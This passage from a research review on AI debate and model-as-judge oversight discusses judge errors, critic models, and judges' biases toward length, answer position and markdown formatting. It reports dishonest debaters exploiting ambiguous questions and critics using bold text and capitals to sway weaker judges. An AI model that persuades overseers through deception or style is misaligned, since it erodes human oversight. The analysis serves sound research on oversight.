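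To see why debates failed, the researchers read 24 transcripts in which the strongest judge chose wrongly even though nothing was hidden from it. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA. In six of them, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question, and in two it steered an inattentive judge towards only part of the question. The researchers do not attribute any of the 24 errors to tone, but reviewing wrong verdicts is a poor way to detect its effect, as it was with the human judges of hidden stories.

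### Does it matter less who is speaking?

Kenton and colleagues also rated five debaters by how often they persuaded the judge. The ratings differed less when nothing was hidden from the judge than when the judge didn't have the article. The researchers suggest that judges depend more on the debaters for information they can't get themselves.

This fits the idea that hidden information makes the speaker matter more, but stronger evidence would also bring the ratings closer together even if the judge gave the speakers exactly as much weight as before. Suppose that, in the log-odds model, the better debater has an advantage of 0.4 whichever answer it defends. When the content evidence is weak (*c* = 0.2), this debater wins 59.8% of its debates, averaged over both answers. When the evidence is strong (*c* = 2.0), it wins only 54.2%, because the right answer usually wins regardless of who defends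 it. On the scale that Kenton and colleagues used, the gap between the two debaters' ratings would drop from 86 points to 37.

A debater's skill also includes finding good quotations, which matters only when there is an article to quote. So the narrower ratings don't show that a visible question makes judges less sensitive to style.

### When a critic helps

By 2026, Elasky and colleagues could test much stronger models, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it acted as critic, saying whether the solution was right and why. The critic was free to agree. The weaker judge could see the problem, the solution and the arguments. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

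They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores poorly even if most solutions are correct. The table also shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
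|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate.

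Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic is useful only if it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and if the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained, and the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less often when there was a critic. The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain, so rebuttals added little.

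A judge's skill at solving the problems did not predict whether it would gain. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself but gained 14 points. Checking a flaw that somebody has pointed out is evidently much easier than finding the solution.

These results fit the commenter's guess that debate needed more capable models, since the three pairs that gained were the most capable. But five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and we can't tell which condition mattered because both failed together. Carro and colleagues' 2026 results are less encouraging. Among the model judges they tested on unfamiliar science without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly.

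The smaller gpt-oss model could see the whole program. Without a critic, it usually worked through the program, but once a critic had spoken, it mostly summarised what each side had said. This drop in checking is the most relevant finding for the effect of style, because a judge that summarises instead of checking depends on the speakers much as a judge who can't see the text does, even though it could check everything.

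This habit did the judge no harm here, because the critic was about as accurate as the judge and could give its honest opinion. It could do harm with a critic trained to win. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critics who used bold text and capitals easily swayed a judge with limited reasoning, although the judge could read the whole solution. Elasky and colleagues did not vary how the critic wrote, so they identified judges who might be open to style but did not measure its effect.

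### Length and position with older judges

Greater ability does not replace a missing source. Kumar and colleagues found that, without the document, a much more expensive judge did hardly better than a cheap one. Greater ability could still make a judge harder to sway, and Khan and colleagues measured two relevant presentation effects in their model judges.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, then held a tournament between the six debaters on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters with higher word targets earned clearly higher ratings. The researchers took this as a bias towards length and began to reject arguments outside a fixed length range. But the extra words may have added content, and because only one model judged the tournament, it can't show whether a weaker judge would have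 favoured length even more.

To test the effect of position, each judge saw the same debate twice, with the answers swapped. The weakest judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, changed its verdicts most often, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people were. This is some evidence that more able judges lean less towards one position, but a weaker judge also gets less out of the arguments, so the same lean would change more of its verdicts.

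Training also seems to affect how much the order of the answers sways a judge. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that turns a model into an assistant, always chose answer A. GPT-4-Turbo still had some bias, sometimes even when it was confident. In a quarter of cases, it was more than 98% confident both times, although swapping the answers had reversed its verdict.

Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favoured one position, and did so more after a debate than when they answered alone. Khan and colleagues had found the opposite in people.

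### Formatting, length and newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five model judges on pairs of answers with the same content. In one set, one answer was in plain prose and the other used markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. In another set, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but supposedly no better. The judges could see everything and could call a tie, which was the right verdict in each case.

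Each score below is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer. Zero means no preference.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Ability does not explain this pattern. Soumik classes Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o as frontier models, and they include the judges with the strongest and weakest preferences for markdown. Within the Gemini family, the more capable model scored slightly higher on both measures. The two preferences also don't always occur together, since Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred markdown but not length. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger judges may behave differently.

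With 50 pairs, the standard error of such a score can be as large as 0.14, so the scores closest to zero could be due to chance. The paper's summary of its claims describes all five judges as preferring concise answers, but the figures for length contradict this.

The markdown preferences are large. If Gemini 2.5 Pro never called a tie, a score of +0.76 would mean that it chose markdown 88% of the time, which is 2.0 in log-odds. In the worked example, a style weight of 2 lowered an informed judge's average accuracy from 88% to 74%. But a judge might rely on formatting only when it sees no other difference between two answers, in which case the preference would reduce its accuracy only slightly. There is some evidence of this for length, since all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time when Soumik cut the other one off partway. The experiment had no similar test in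 which the markdown answer was worse.

Soumik also reports almost no position bias, with scores of 0.04 or less. This was an easy test because the judge only had to notice that the two answers were identical, whereas a debate judge has to choose between different speeches. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that some were much more affected by the order of answers than others. Most were affected even more when one answer was a wordier version of the other with the same meaning.

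The procedure a judge follows may matter as much as the model used. Soumik's most effective procedure had the judge reason step by step and score the answers on five criteria, then repeat the comparison with the answers swapped. If the verdicts differed, the result was a tie. With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human preferences on 71.0% of 400 comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4 on 69.5%. The gap is too small to show that either is better, though Flash cost about a fifteenth as much. Agreement with people doesn't show that a judge resists the influence of formatting, because people may like formatting too.

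### Two annotators and thirty pairs

A preference for markdown is a bias only if the formatting doesn't make the answer better. To check this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges preferred it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o on 53%.

Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate. Treating the people's 57% as a single share of 30 pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 73%. The judge at 97% is well outside that range, so it almost certainly favored markdown more than these two people did. The judge at 73% differs from them by 17 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

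The sample is even weaker evidence about people in general, because it includes only two annotators. If individual rates typically differ from the average by 20 points, the mean of two people would have a standard error of 14 points, however many pairs they compared. Two other annotators might well have averaged 40% or 70%.

People did seem to favour bold text in the much larger set of French chatbot votes, but those answers could also have differed in quality, which Soumik tried to rule out by using matched pairs. A few hundred people each comparing a handful of matched pairs would give a far better estimate of how human and model judges differ than two people comparing thirty.
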